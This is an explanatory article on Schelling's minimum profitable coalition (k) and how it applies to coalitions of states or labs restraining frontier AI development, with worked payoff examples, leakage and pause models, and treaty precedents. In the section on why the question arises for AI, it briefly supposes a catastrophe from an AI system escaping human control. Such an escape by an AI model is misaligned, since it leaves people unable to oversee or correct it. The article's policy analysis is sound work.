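# Minimum profitable coalitions for supplying global AI safety

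## What is a minimum profitable coalition?

A minimum profitable coalition is the smallest group whose members all gain from supplying a public good even if everyone else benefits without contributing. The economist Thomas Schelling called the size of this group k in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a study of either-or choices that affect other people, such as whether to wear a helmet in a hockey game or ratify a nuclear treaty. The idea is relevant to advanced artificial intelligence because few companies and states can build the most powerful systems, but a disaster caused by any one of them could affect everyone. If k is small enough, a handful of those companies or states could hold back for their own benefit, without waiting for the rest of the world to agree.

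### Free-riding

A public good benefits everyone, including those who do not help to supply it. Economists usually require that nobody can be excluded from the good and that one person's use leaves no less for others. The textbook chapter *Getting Organized and Taking Action* illustrates these properties with a banana, which has neither, and a defence against asteroids, which has both. The owner of a banana can keep other people from eating it, and it is gone once eaten. If the United States built a shield against asteroids, it could not leave the rest of the Earth unprotected, and protecting one country would not reduce the protection of another.

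*The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by the political theorist Russell Hardin, begins with an everyday example, drivers who could each pay a little extra for a less polluting car. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 drivers, an exhaust filter costs its owner $100 a year and cleans the air by an amount worth 30 cents a year to every driver. If all 1,000 fit filters, each driver gets $300 worth of cleaner air for $100 and comes out $200 ahead. But a driver who decides alone spends $100 and gets back 30 cents, so going without saves $99.70 whether or not the neighbours have filters. As a result, nobody fits one, and every driver misses out on the $200 gain.

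A driver who breathes the cleaner air but skips the filter is a free-rider, an actor that enjoys a public good without contributing to it. The town is in a many-person prisoner's dilemma. In the two-person version, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Hardin likens the two-person game to an ordinary exchange, my car for your $5,000. If one party tries to keep both the car and the money, the other walks away and the cheat gets nothing. In a large group, those who cooperate can't respond this way without giving up the clean air themselves.

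### Schelling's definition of k

Schelling wanted a definition that would carry the prisoner's dilemma from two people to any number, n. It has four conditions.

1. All n individuals face the same either-or choice, with the same payoffs.
2. One of the two options is better for each individual whatever the others do. (Game theorists call it the dominant choice. In the town it is to go without a filter.)
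3. Whichever option an individual takes, that individual is better off the more of the others take the costly one.
4. There is some number k, greater than 1, such that if k or more individuals take the costly option and the rest do not, those who take it are better off than if nobody had. If fewer than k take it, they are not.

In the town, k is 334. When 333 drivers fit filters, each of them gets $99.90 worth of cleaner air, ten cents less than the filter cost. One more filter raises the benefit to $100.20, so each of the 334 owners gains 20 cents. The other 666 drivers get the same $100.20 without paying anything. In general, when fewer than k people act, they end up worse off than if nobody had acted. With 200 filters, for example, each owner loses $40 while everyone else gains $60. When k or more act, they all gain, but the people who stay out gain more. Schelling's description of the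 smallest group that can profit includes the phrase "though resentful of the free riders".

Schelling drew this as two rising lines on a graph, with the number of cooperators along the bottom. The upper line starts at zero and shows the payoff to someone who stays out. The lower line starts below zero and shows the payoff to a member. The number of cooperators at which the lower line reaches zero is k. If it reaches zero only when everyone cooperates, k equals n, and an agreement is worth signing only if everyone signs it.

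A coalition is profitable if its members are better off than they would be if nobody acted. A member might do better still by leaving while the others carry on, so a profitable coalition is not necessarily stable. Reaching k also doesn't mean that the population gets as much of the good as it would want. The town's total gain, after costs, is $66,800 with 334 filters and $200,000 with 1,000. Finally, k depends only on the members' own gains, so a profitable coalition can harm everyone outside it. Schelling warned that people who organise to escape a dilemma of this kind may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators setting up a monopoly.

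The members also cannot do much about the free-riders. Hardin observes in the encyclopedia entry that once a subgroup of size k finds the good worth supplying on its own, it cannot punish the rest by stopping without hurting itself.

Measuring a coalition by its number of members makes sense only because the first condition makes everyone alike. Schelling allowed one simple exception, in which an individual who affects others twice as strongly, and whom others affect twice as strongly, can count as a coalition of two. States and companies differ in much more complicated ways, so the number of members is a poor guide to whether a coalition of them is large enough.

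### The lighthouse and the whales

Whether a coalition can reach a given k depends on how people outside it affect the good. Schelling compared two cases involving ships.

In the first, shipowners want a lighthouse and need enough contributors that each one's share of the cost is less than the light is worth to them. Suppose the light costs $10,000 a year and is worth $600 a year to each owner (the figures are again invented). Sixteen owners would pay $625 each and be worse off. Seventeen would pay about $588 each and gain, so k is 17. It stays 17 whether the port has 20 owners or 2,000, because free-riders do not dim the light for those who pay.

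The second case concerns whalers who agree to limit their catch. Outsiders go on killing whales, including those the members spare. The key figure is therefore n − k, the number of unrestrained vessels the scheme can tolerate. If enough boats hunt without limit, the members will not benefit from their restraint, however many of them there are. Schelling made the same point about a toll road, where drivers who stay at home will not reduce congestion if an endless supply of other cars is waiting to fill the space.

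A third example, of a crowded harbour, shows how quickly the second kind of arithmetic can make a coalition harder to sustain. The harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once, and some of the 100 vessel owners agree to operate only a third of the time. If 90 join, they have 30 vessels out at any moment, and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. If the number of owners rises to 120, all of them have to join, since a third of 120 is already 40. The 20 extra owners raise k from 90 to 120 and leave no room for free-riders. With one more owner, the scheme would fail even if everybody took part.

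The incentive to stay out also differs. A whaler outside the agreement catches more when the others hold back, so the reward for free-riding grows as more whalers join. With the lighthouse, each owner who joins lowers the cost of a share.

### Privileged groups, and groups that come close

Eight years before Schelling's article, the economist Mancur Olson asked which groups manage to supply themselves with a public good. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) distinguishes three kinds of group.

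A privileged group has at least one member who gains so much from the good that paying its full cost alone would be worthwhile. Olson presumed that such a group would get the good with or without any organisation, although it might fail for a while if every member able to pay waited for another to do so. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for each member to notice whether the others are contributing. It may or may not get the good, and it needs some coordination to do so. In a latent group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. Olson concluded that such a group will not get the good unless someone forces its members to contribute or gives contributors a private reward.

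David Hume described this contrast in the eighteenth century, in a passage the encyclopedia entry quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. With a thousand neighbours, such an agreement is impossible because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

In Schelling's notation, a privileged group is one where k = 1. If a single country would gain enough from an asteroid shield to build it alone, the world is a privileged group with respect to asteroids. Strictly, this case lies outside Schelling's definition, which requires k to be greater than 1. If one actor profits by supplying the good while nobody else does, holding back is no longer its better choice whatever the others do, so the second condition fails and the group is not in a prisoner's dilemma. That member will supply the good anyway,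 but others may or may not contribute.

In *Collective Action* (1982), Hardin redefined Olson's classes of groups in terms of k. Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of graduate students' reading notes on the book, quotes its definition of k as the size of a subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" without help from the rest. A group is privileged if k is 1, latent if k is more than 1, and intermediate if k is only slightly more than 1. On Hardin's account, a group's overall size has no logical connection with whether it succeeds, whereas Olson thought that small groups would succeed where large ones failed. A population of millions in which two members could profitably supply the good is almost privileged, and so better placed than a group of ten in which all ten must contribute. The members of the small subgroup still have a dilemma to solve among themselves, but two or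 three parties can watch one another and bargain in a way that millions cannot.

The same point arose in international relations. Hegemonic stability theory explains cooperation between states by the presence of a hegemon, a single state strong enough to provide or enforce it. In effect, the theory holds that the world gets public goods only when k = 1. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) argues that the theory has to assume that states cannot act collectively, which is the point at issue. Snidal's formal models show that a hegemon's decline can lead to an outcome that is better for the states as a whole and more fairly shared. Hegemony is then a special case of cooperation. Two or three middling powers can do together what none of them would do alone if they can coordinate, though Snidal's result does not guarantee that they will.

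### Why the question arises for AI

The companies that matter most here are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Training these models takes vast computing power, supplied by specialised chips in very large data centres. An AI catastrophe is harm on a global scale, whether from a system that escapes human control or from people who use one to make, say, a biological weapon. Neither harm would stop at the borders of a coalition, as the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out, so a lower risk of catastrophe is a public good. One way to supply this good is restraint, which means slowing, pausing or limiting dangerous AI development, even though the actor that does so gives something up.

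*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shortage of AI safety to the usual reasons that public goods are undersupplied. A company bears the whole cost of its precautions but captures only part of the benefit, and any company or state can hope that others will take precautions instead. States also compete with each other. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), countries benefit when other nations restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantages in development.

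Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea, and an open letter with over 1,300 signatures from computer scientists asked Washington to support international work on the tools needed for such a slowdown. The obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. But the firms also share an interest in avoiding disaster, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model permanently ends both firms' profits, regardless of which one was ahead.

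The number of actors who must hold back, k, depends on how dangerous the technology is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) models the launch of self-improving AI as a two-player game with risk level r. If the risks from two launches add up, then at r = 3/4 the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 1/4 a launch is beneficial, and at r = 3/2 it harms even the player who launches. These results follow if, for example, a launch benefits the player who makes it by 1 and harms each player by r. With those payoffs, k = 2 at r = 3/4, because a player who holds back alone is worse off, but both gain if they hold back together. At r = 3/2, k = 1, because a player does better by holding back even if the other launches. At r = 1/4 there is no profitable coalition, because both players prefer that both launch.

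If one launch is as dangerous as two, a player who holds back alone gains no safety, so k rises from 1 to 2 at the same level of risk, r = 3/2. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, because each player is content to hold back as long as the other does.

Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that great powers could act as a privileged group, contributing to AI safety for their own reasons, for instance by enforcing standards that suit them. They add that powers acting separately might also provoke one another into racing. Olson's term "privileged group" applies only if one power would gain from restraint even while every rival kept building. If restraint benefits a power only when a second power joins it, the world is in Hardin's intermediate position, and the two have to reach an agreement.

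Restraint in AI may resemble either Schelling's lighthouse or his whaling example. It is like the lighthouse to the extent that free-riders could not build dangerous AI themselves. Most states are in that position, and they can enjoy the lower risk without undoing any of it. Restraint is like whaling once there is a capable outsider, meaning a non-member that could build dangerous AI within the period the coalition means to cover. One capable outsider may be enough to make everyone else's restraint pointless. The number of capable outsiders depends largely on who can get the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that chips are scarce enough for international governance to focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the sensitive goods on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group,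 the club of states that controls nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Those figures describe training at the frontier in mid-2025. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with much less computing power, there will be more capable outsiders.

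## What exactly would the coalition supply?

"AI safety" includes restraint, research into controlling AI systems, and defences against people who misuse them. Outsiders benefit from all three, but k varies widely among them because it depends on how the efforts of separate actors combine.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the standard theory of public goods assumed that contributions add up, as Hardin's exhaust filters do. He described two other possibilities. Under a best-shot rule, only the greatest single effort counts, and everyone benefits from it. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest effort provides. The classic illustration of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along one stretch of shore, so the height of the lowest stretch determines how well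 the whole island is protected.

When contributions add up, k is calculated as it was for the town's 334 filters. A best-shot good requires effort from only one actor, so k is 1 if any single actor values the result at more than it costs. Otherwise, k is the number of actors needed to share the cost, as with Schelling's lighthouse. For a weakest-link good, k is the number of actors on whom the good depends.

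A weakest-link good can still be supplied when k is large, because an islander who skimps on the wall floods their own land along with everyone else's, so nobody can free-ride. The temptation to leave the work to others is much greater with a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had subjects contribute in turn and found, as the theory predicts, the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

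Restraint on AI, like the sea wall, needs nearly everyone to take part. But islanders who cheat save only the cost of some wall, whereas an AI developer that defects may get ahead of everyone else. The research group AI Impacts (2016) listed a separate category, "mutual restraint", for goods that countries supply by not doing something. Its example was nuclear non-proliferation, which is difficult because many countries have strong reasons to keep a deterrent. Restraint on AI belongs in the same category.

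### Research that one actor can pay for

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Once someone has published a method that works, anyone can use it, and discovering it again adds nothing. Blomquist and colleagues therefore treat breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) as a best-shot good. They suggest concentrating resources on a few key problems and then sharing the solutions worldwide.

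For this kind of work, k may well be 1. A government or company could gain enough from its own research to justify funding all of it, even if every rival reads the results for free. Restraint and research can also go together. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a company that drops out of the race can keep supplying public safety research, and would probably have more resources to spend on it.

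*Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier labs to release small "analog" versions of their models for outsiders to study. A lab's contribution might be small, since the paper estimates that making an analog takes one extra distillation run, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The paper also predicts that the outsiders' findings would improve the safety of the lab's own model. If that is right, a lab would profit from releasing an analog even if no other lab did. But the requirement would hardly be necessary if labs already believed this.

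One reason for their reluctance may be that some safety work also makes AI more powerful, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for seeing inside a model, for instance, help its overseers but may also help engineers build a riskier one. The paper lists testing protocols, incident response, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content as fairly easy to separate from capabilities, and technical alignment research, improvements in reliability and methods for supervising very capable systems as harder to separate. It does not estimate how much safety work falls on each list, but the second includes much of what a country would most want its rivals to have.

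This entanglement can raise k. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and lowers the risk to each of two rival powers by an amount each values at $15 billion. Either power would gain $5 billion by doing the work and publishing it alone. But if publication also shifts $8 billion of competitive advantage from the publisher to its rival, a power that publishes alone loses $3 billion. If each carries out and publishes a project like this, the two shifts cancel and each gains $20 billion, so k has risen from 1 to 2. Each would gain $3 billion more if the other published and it did not, so what was a best-shot good has become a prisoner's dilemma.

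Blomquist and colleagues suggest passing results through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principles while withholding sensitive details. Advanced countries outside the rivalry could also act as "safety entrepreneurs", although the states with the most advanced AI are competing. The paper also warns that a company may present capabilities work as safety research, and that calling safety a global public good may blur the responsibility of the few developers who create most of the danger. It recommends matching the remedy to the problem, because it would waste time to negotiate a treaty for something one organisation can do alone, or to press individual firms for something that only an international agreement can deliver.

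A published method protects nobody until developers use it. Discovering the method is a best-shot good, but its adoption may depend on the least careful developer.

### Defences against misuse

Protection against misuse is partly the sum of separate contributions. Each repaired flaw in widely used software leaves attackers with one fewer way in, and each laboratory that checks who is ordering dangerous genetic material makes a biological attack a little harder. A group can therefore make progress without everyone's help. Blomquist and colleagues put common standards for safety assessment in this category and compare them with the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals, which needed wide participation from both the countries that made the chemicals and those that used them.

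Safeguards inside AI models are closer to a weakest link. Someone refused by one model can try another, so protection depends on the least guarded model that can do the job. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which concerns models whose parameters anyone can download, expects severe limits on access to drive users to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western regulation. For refusals to be effective, the coalition must therefore include every supplier of a sufficiently capable model. Once such a model is available for download, it would also have to include everyone who has a copy, which no coalition could do.

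### Restraint and the least careful developer

Restraint on building uncontrollable AI comes closest to the sea wall. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, a safety threshold rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, and the risk grows with the distance above it. The other firm's caution makes no difference, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. A firm far below the threshold can keep developing without adding any danger. The coalition therefore has to include everyone who could cross the threshold soon, which is far fewer than everyone who builds AI.

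How close k comes to the number of capable developers depends on how dangerous each one is. Suppose five developers could each build such a system, and each has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all five go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 67%. If four hold back, it drops to 20%, so the four reduce the risk substantially even though the fifth goes ahead. If each developer's chance were 90%, the same four would only reduce the risk from near certainty to 90%.

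Whether the developers' systems fail independently matters just as much. If all five developers rely on the same flawed method, so that either all of their systems fail or none do, the four gain nothing by holding back, as in the stag hunt. A coalition that leaves out one capable developer is therefore worth least when the technology is very dangerous or the developers are likely to make the same mistake.

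The problem remains even if every developer wants only what is best for the world. Each may misjudge the danger, and the more developers act separately, the more likely one of them is to go ahead when it shouldn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to this effect, known as the "unilateralist's curse".

### Leakage

Leakage is the share of a coalition's risk reduction that outsiders undo by continuing or speeding up AI development. If the members' restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points and outsiders add back 15, leakage is 75%.

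When coalition members slow down, outsiders may work faster because first place now looks within reach. Engineers who want to keep building can move to a company that will let them, and whole companies can move to countries with looser rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Capital can move too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that investors who have bet on speed will resist a slowdown. If a lab slows down anyway, a rival can rent the data centres. Outsiders can also copy from the members' publications and products, and members cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

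However, copying also partly helps the coalition, because outsiders have less to copy when members stop advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a leading country and a follower six months behind, using assumptions largely taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap. The 81% is derived from the model's assumptions, not measured, but the mechanism is plausible wherever followers rely heavily on copying.

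Leakage can also exceed 100%. Gan considers a cap on the leader's monthly risk and a rule that the leader must do its research with older models. The leader's programme alone has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, which the cap lowers to 65% and the rule to 68%. But when the follower is racing too, the global risk rises from 80% with no restraint to 97% under the cap and 87% under the rule. Both measures slow the leader mainly in the last stretch, when AI is most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up at high capability.

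A complete halt lowers the risk much more in the same model. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the global risk falls to 29%, and if both countries stop, it falls to 27%. On these figures, the second member adds little to a one-year pause but matters for a longer one, because a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

### Preventing a catastrophe or delaying it

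Restraint prevents a catastrophe if nobody builds the dangerous system until someone knows how to control it, but only delays the catastrophe if an outsider later builds the same system with no better precautions. The front-runner can supply a delay alone by slowing down and using its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". So k is 1 for a delay, but the delay can last no longer than the lead. Prevention requires every capable developer to hold back for as long as the danger lasts, or to adopt the safety methods that others have found.

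A delay can still be worth having if safety researchers use the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for what a month is worth. It uses the hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe strikes now if it has not already done so. Adding up the hazard over the whole period of development gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The value of a month's pause, measured in the amount of H it removes, is

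v = mA − w

where A is the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces it, and w is the hazard from AI systems that already exist, which continues during the pause. At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month removes about 0.117. If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds risk.

The value of a month's pause falls as development continues, because existing systems become more dangerous and there is less hazard left to avert. In the scenario, it turns negative shortly before month 16. A pause is worth more if the lab moves the computing power it had used for capabilities into safety work. Researchers then learn about twice as fast, and a month's pause at the start removes 0.255. But if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, a later pause could be better than an early one.

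The formula is more useful than the numbers, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan chose m so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the reduction the AI Futures Project judged that strict safety assessments could achieve.

A pause could itself do harm, because some people would die before AI could extend their lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day. He assumes that AI far beyond human ability could raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, launching it at once gives them a longer expected life than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If safety improves with time, some delay is often better,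 usually less than ten years. A long wait doesn't help if safety improves very fast, because a short one is enough, or very slowly, because the risk falls too little. Counting future generations could justify a much longer wait. Two states that agree on the danger could therefore still disagree about whether a ten-year pause is worth supplying.

The remaining risk depends even more on what happens after the pause than on the pause's length. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that when both countries pause for 24 months, the remaining risk is 7% if the first to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for example by using its AI for defence. If the follower also finishes, the risk is 79%, because the follower builds up safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader. A coalition that cannot count on such a defence therefore has a strong reason to share its safety findings with outsiders,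 including the rivals it least wants to help.

### Does safety pay for itself?

One could object that safety is only partly a public good, because safer models sell better and precautions first protect the company or country that takes them. If so, companies and countries would supply much of this safety out of self-interest, without a coalition.

Private benefits lower k. Suppose each exhaust filter in Hardin's town also added $40 a year to the value of the car. The smallest profitable group would fall from 334 drivers to 201. If the filter added more than $100, every driver would fit one and there would be no dilemma. Some safety work also has private benefits. Customers notice when an AI agent deletes their files, so a lab that prevents this can expect them to pay for it. A government that secures its own networks gets most of the benefit itself.

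The drug industry shows what gives companies a strong private return on safety. Drug companies compete fiercely but rarely cut corners on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits regulators who demand extensive testing, courts that make companies pay for harm, and patients and doctors who prefer medicines with a proven record. These pressures are all much weaker in AI, where customers struggle to judge how safe a model is and often aren't the ones at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many of the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of sexual images that someone else has generated. Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, since buying it gives no protection against the other models.

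Labs have a financial interest in avoiding disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that preventing an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would preserve public trust and protect profits across the industry. But because an accident at one lab would hurt them all, prevention is a public good among the labs, and each may leave the others to pay for it. Their shared interest makes a small coalition of companies easier to form, but they still need one. Private returns support restraint least, because a lab can't sell a model it decides not to build.

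## How is the required size worked out when members differ?

How much restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how much of the world's dangerous AI development stops. One superpower may account for more of that development than fifty smaller states, so counting all members equally gives the wrong k.

Schelling mentioned a way round this problem but did not pursue it. Neighbours may differ in how smoky their furnaces are and in how much laundry they hang out. The damage to each neighbour is the total smoke multiplied by that neighbour's own laundry. For AI, the smoke corresponds to an actor's share of dangerous development, and the laundry to the harm that actor would suffer in a catastrophe.

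### The formula

Coverage, written q, is the share of the world's dangerous AI development that coalition members control. It is 0 if nobody holds back and 1 if everybody does.

Suppose an actor puts the chance of catastrophe at p if nobody holds back, and would lose L if it happened. Its expected loss is p × L. Outsiders undo a fraction l of any reduction in risk (the leakage), so restraint by the whole world would be worth

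v = p × L × (1 − l)

A coalition with coverage q delivers the fraction q of this, or v × q.

Members also bear two costs. One is a fixed cost, a, for such things as inspections and idle data centres, which a member pays however many others join. The other is the race loss, the advantage a member gives up to outsiders who keep building. It would be b if all the world's development continued outside the coalition, and it shrinks as coverage grows, so it equals b × (1 − q). Compared with a world where nobody holds back, a member's net gain is

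v × q − a − b × (1 − q)

The member breaks even when this is zero. Collecting the terms in q gives the coverage it needs:

q ≥ (a + b) / (v + b)

Each member must meet this condition with its own numbers, so the most demanding member sets the requirement for the whole coalition. If a member's a is greater than its v, the right-hand side is above 1, and that member would not gain even if the whole world joined.

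Keeping l fixed is a simplification. A coalition of the whole world would have no outsiders to cause leakage, so the formula undervalues very large coalitions.

### The two-power example

The following numbers are invented, and later sections vary them. The United States controls 0.55 of dangerous AI development, China 0.30 and the rest of the world 0.15. All three have the same estimates and costs: L = 100, p = 10%, l = 0.2, a = 2 and b = 6. Full restraint is therefore worth v = 0.10 × 100 × 0.8 = 8 to each, and each needs coverage of (2 + 6) / (8 + 6), or about 0.57.

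The United States alone falls just short of profiting. It gains 8 × 0.55 = 4.4 from the lower risk, but bears 2 in fixed costs and loses 6 × 0.45 = 2.7 in the race, a net loss of 0.3. If China joins, coverage is 0.85 and each of the two has a net gain of 3.9. No actor can profit alone, so k = 2.

| Coalition | Coverage | Benefit | Fixed cost | Race loss | Net gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
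| China | 0.30 | 2.4 | 2 | 4.2 | −3.8 |
| China and the rest | 0.45 | 3.6 | 2 | 3.3 | −1.7 |
| United States | 0.55 | 4.4 | 2 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| United States and the rest | 0.70 | 5.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| United States and China | 0.85 | 6.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | 8.0 | 2 | 0 | 6.0 |

A 10% chance of catastrophe is in line with published models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game between two states and puts the risk from racing at 15%. It cites surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes 10% as a minimum, partly because states that thought the risk much lower would have little reason to negotiate. The race loss of 6 is harder to defend because it is small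 beside the catastrophe loss of 100, and a larger race prize would raise the required coverage.

The required coverage is also sensitive to leakage. At 50% leakage, v falls to 5 and the required coverage rises to 0.73. The United States could then no longer profit from a coalition with the rest of the world and would need China. At 75%, the required coverage is 0.94, and the United States and China would each lose 0.8 even if they acted together.

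Costs may also differ between members. If China's fixed cost were 6 instead of 2, perhaps because inspections exposed more of its military secrets, it would need coverage of 0.857 to break even. The pair covers only 0.85, so China would lose 0.1 while the United States would still gain 3.9. The United States could make the coalition profitable for both by paying China 0.2.

### Why a count of members misleads

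Suppose that the remaining 0.15 belongs to five smaller countries with 0.03 each. If China and all five form a coalition, each of the six members loses 1.7. The United States and any one of the five cover 0.58, and both come out ahead, but only by 0.12. That margin would disappear if leakage rose from 20% to 23%. Reporting only k = 2 therefore leaves out which two countries can form a profitable coalition and how large their margin is.

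k is lower when dangerous development is concentrated in a few countries. If twenty countries each controlled 0.05 of it, with the same costs and risks, twelve would have to join. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) make a related point about groups in general. When the cost of a good hardly depends on how many people share it, a larger group is more likely to act because it is more likely to include a few members with both a strong interest in the good and the resources to provide it. Inequality among members strengthens this effect.

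Some environmental treaties could take effect only once enough parties had joined and those parties accounted for a large enough share of world consumption or emissions. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals required eleven ratifications from parties representing two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. The Paris Agreement on climate change required 55 parties and 55% of global emissions, according to UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force*. These conditions protect early signatories, who don't have to restrain themselves until enough others have joined.

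To come into force, the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, needed 55 parties, including developed countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The emissions requirement was harder to meet than the number of parties. The United States, with 36% of those emissions, had decided not to ratify. UNFCCC's *Russian decision on ratification* (2004) explains that only Russia, with 17%, could then bring the total to 55%. The other developed countries had 47% at most. By the time Russia ratified, the protocol had 128 parties, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, which was more than twice the number required.

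However, Russia's 17% measured its emissions in 1990, not how much it was giving up. Its target let it stay at the 1990 level, while the European Union had to cut emissions by 8%. Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, find a similar problem in theory. When countries differ, a large coalition can hold together, but only by including countries that contribute almost nothing. An AI coalition could have the same problem if it counted the data centres of a member that had no plans to build anything dangerous.

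There is also a serious argument for counting members regardless of size. *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (Kolstad, 2014) uses a climate model in which countries vary in size, but each gets the same benefit from a unit of pollution cut, whoever cuts it. Suppose a unit costs 1 to cut and returns 0.4 to every country. Two members together get back 0.8 per unit, which is less than the cost, and three get back 1.2. If countries care only about their own payoffs, the coalition needs three members whether they are large or small, and their size determines only how much pollution they cut.

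Kolstad's result differs because a country's costs grow in proportion to its size and the test is whether the coalition gains as a whole. If three members cut 10, 1 and 1 units, each gets back 4.8. The small countries gain 3.8 each, but the large one loses 5.2. The coalition gains 2.4 in total, but it is profitable for every member only if the small countries compensate the large one.

The two-power example still holds if costs are proportional to size. If the fixed cost were 5 times a member's share, it would be 2.75 for the United States and 1.5 for China. Neither could profit alone, but together the United States would gain 3.15 and China 4.4. However, the United States would need coverage of 0.625, so one small partner would no longer be enough.

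### When partial coverage achieves nothing

So far, safety has been proportional to coverage. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira show that a few actors are most likely to supply a good for everyone else when returns diminish, so that the first contributions achieve the most. If the benefit in the two-power example rose with the square root of coverage, the United States would get 5.9 from holding back alone and come out 1.2 ahead, so k would be 1. Gan's one-year pause roughly fits this pattern, since the leader achieves nearly all of the risk reduction without the follower.

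Returns can also increase. Among the five developers with independent 20% risks, the first to stop lowers the overall risk by 8 percentage points and the last by 20.

In the extreme case, restraint has no benefit until coverage reaches a threshold, say 0.95, and then delivers the full benefit of 8. The United States and China together cover only 0.85, so if they act alone they get no benefit and lose 2.9 each. They need another 0.10, which is two-thirds of what the rest of the world controls. If five countries hold equal shares of the remaining 0.15, four of them must join, which raises k from 2 to 6. Each of the six then gains 5.8. Any actor with more than 0.05 can block the scheme by staying out.

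A threshold may describe AI better than a straight line. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a coalition could track most of the world's AI chips and still fail if the untracked ones were enough for one large training run. Suppose the world has 2 million advanced chips and a dangerous run takes 100,000. Outsiders must hold less than 5% of the total, which puts the threshold at about 0.95. If the world's stock doubles, the same run takes 2.5% of it, and the threshold rises to 0.975.

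Better training methods raise the threshold further. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, the run would need about 33,000 chips after a year, and the threshold for the original stock would be 0.983. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months.

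*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is consistent with this. Its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and would bring as many countries as possible into the coalition over time.

A threshold can weaken the temptation to free-ride. Economists call a good with a threshold a step good. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) explains that a contribution is wasted if too few others contribute and unnecessary if enough already do, but secures the entire good when exactly one more is needed. If the coalition is at 0.94, a country with 0.03 can obtain a benefit of 8 by joining, at a cost of about 2.2. On the straight line, joining would add only 0.24 to its benefit.

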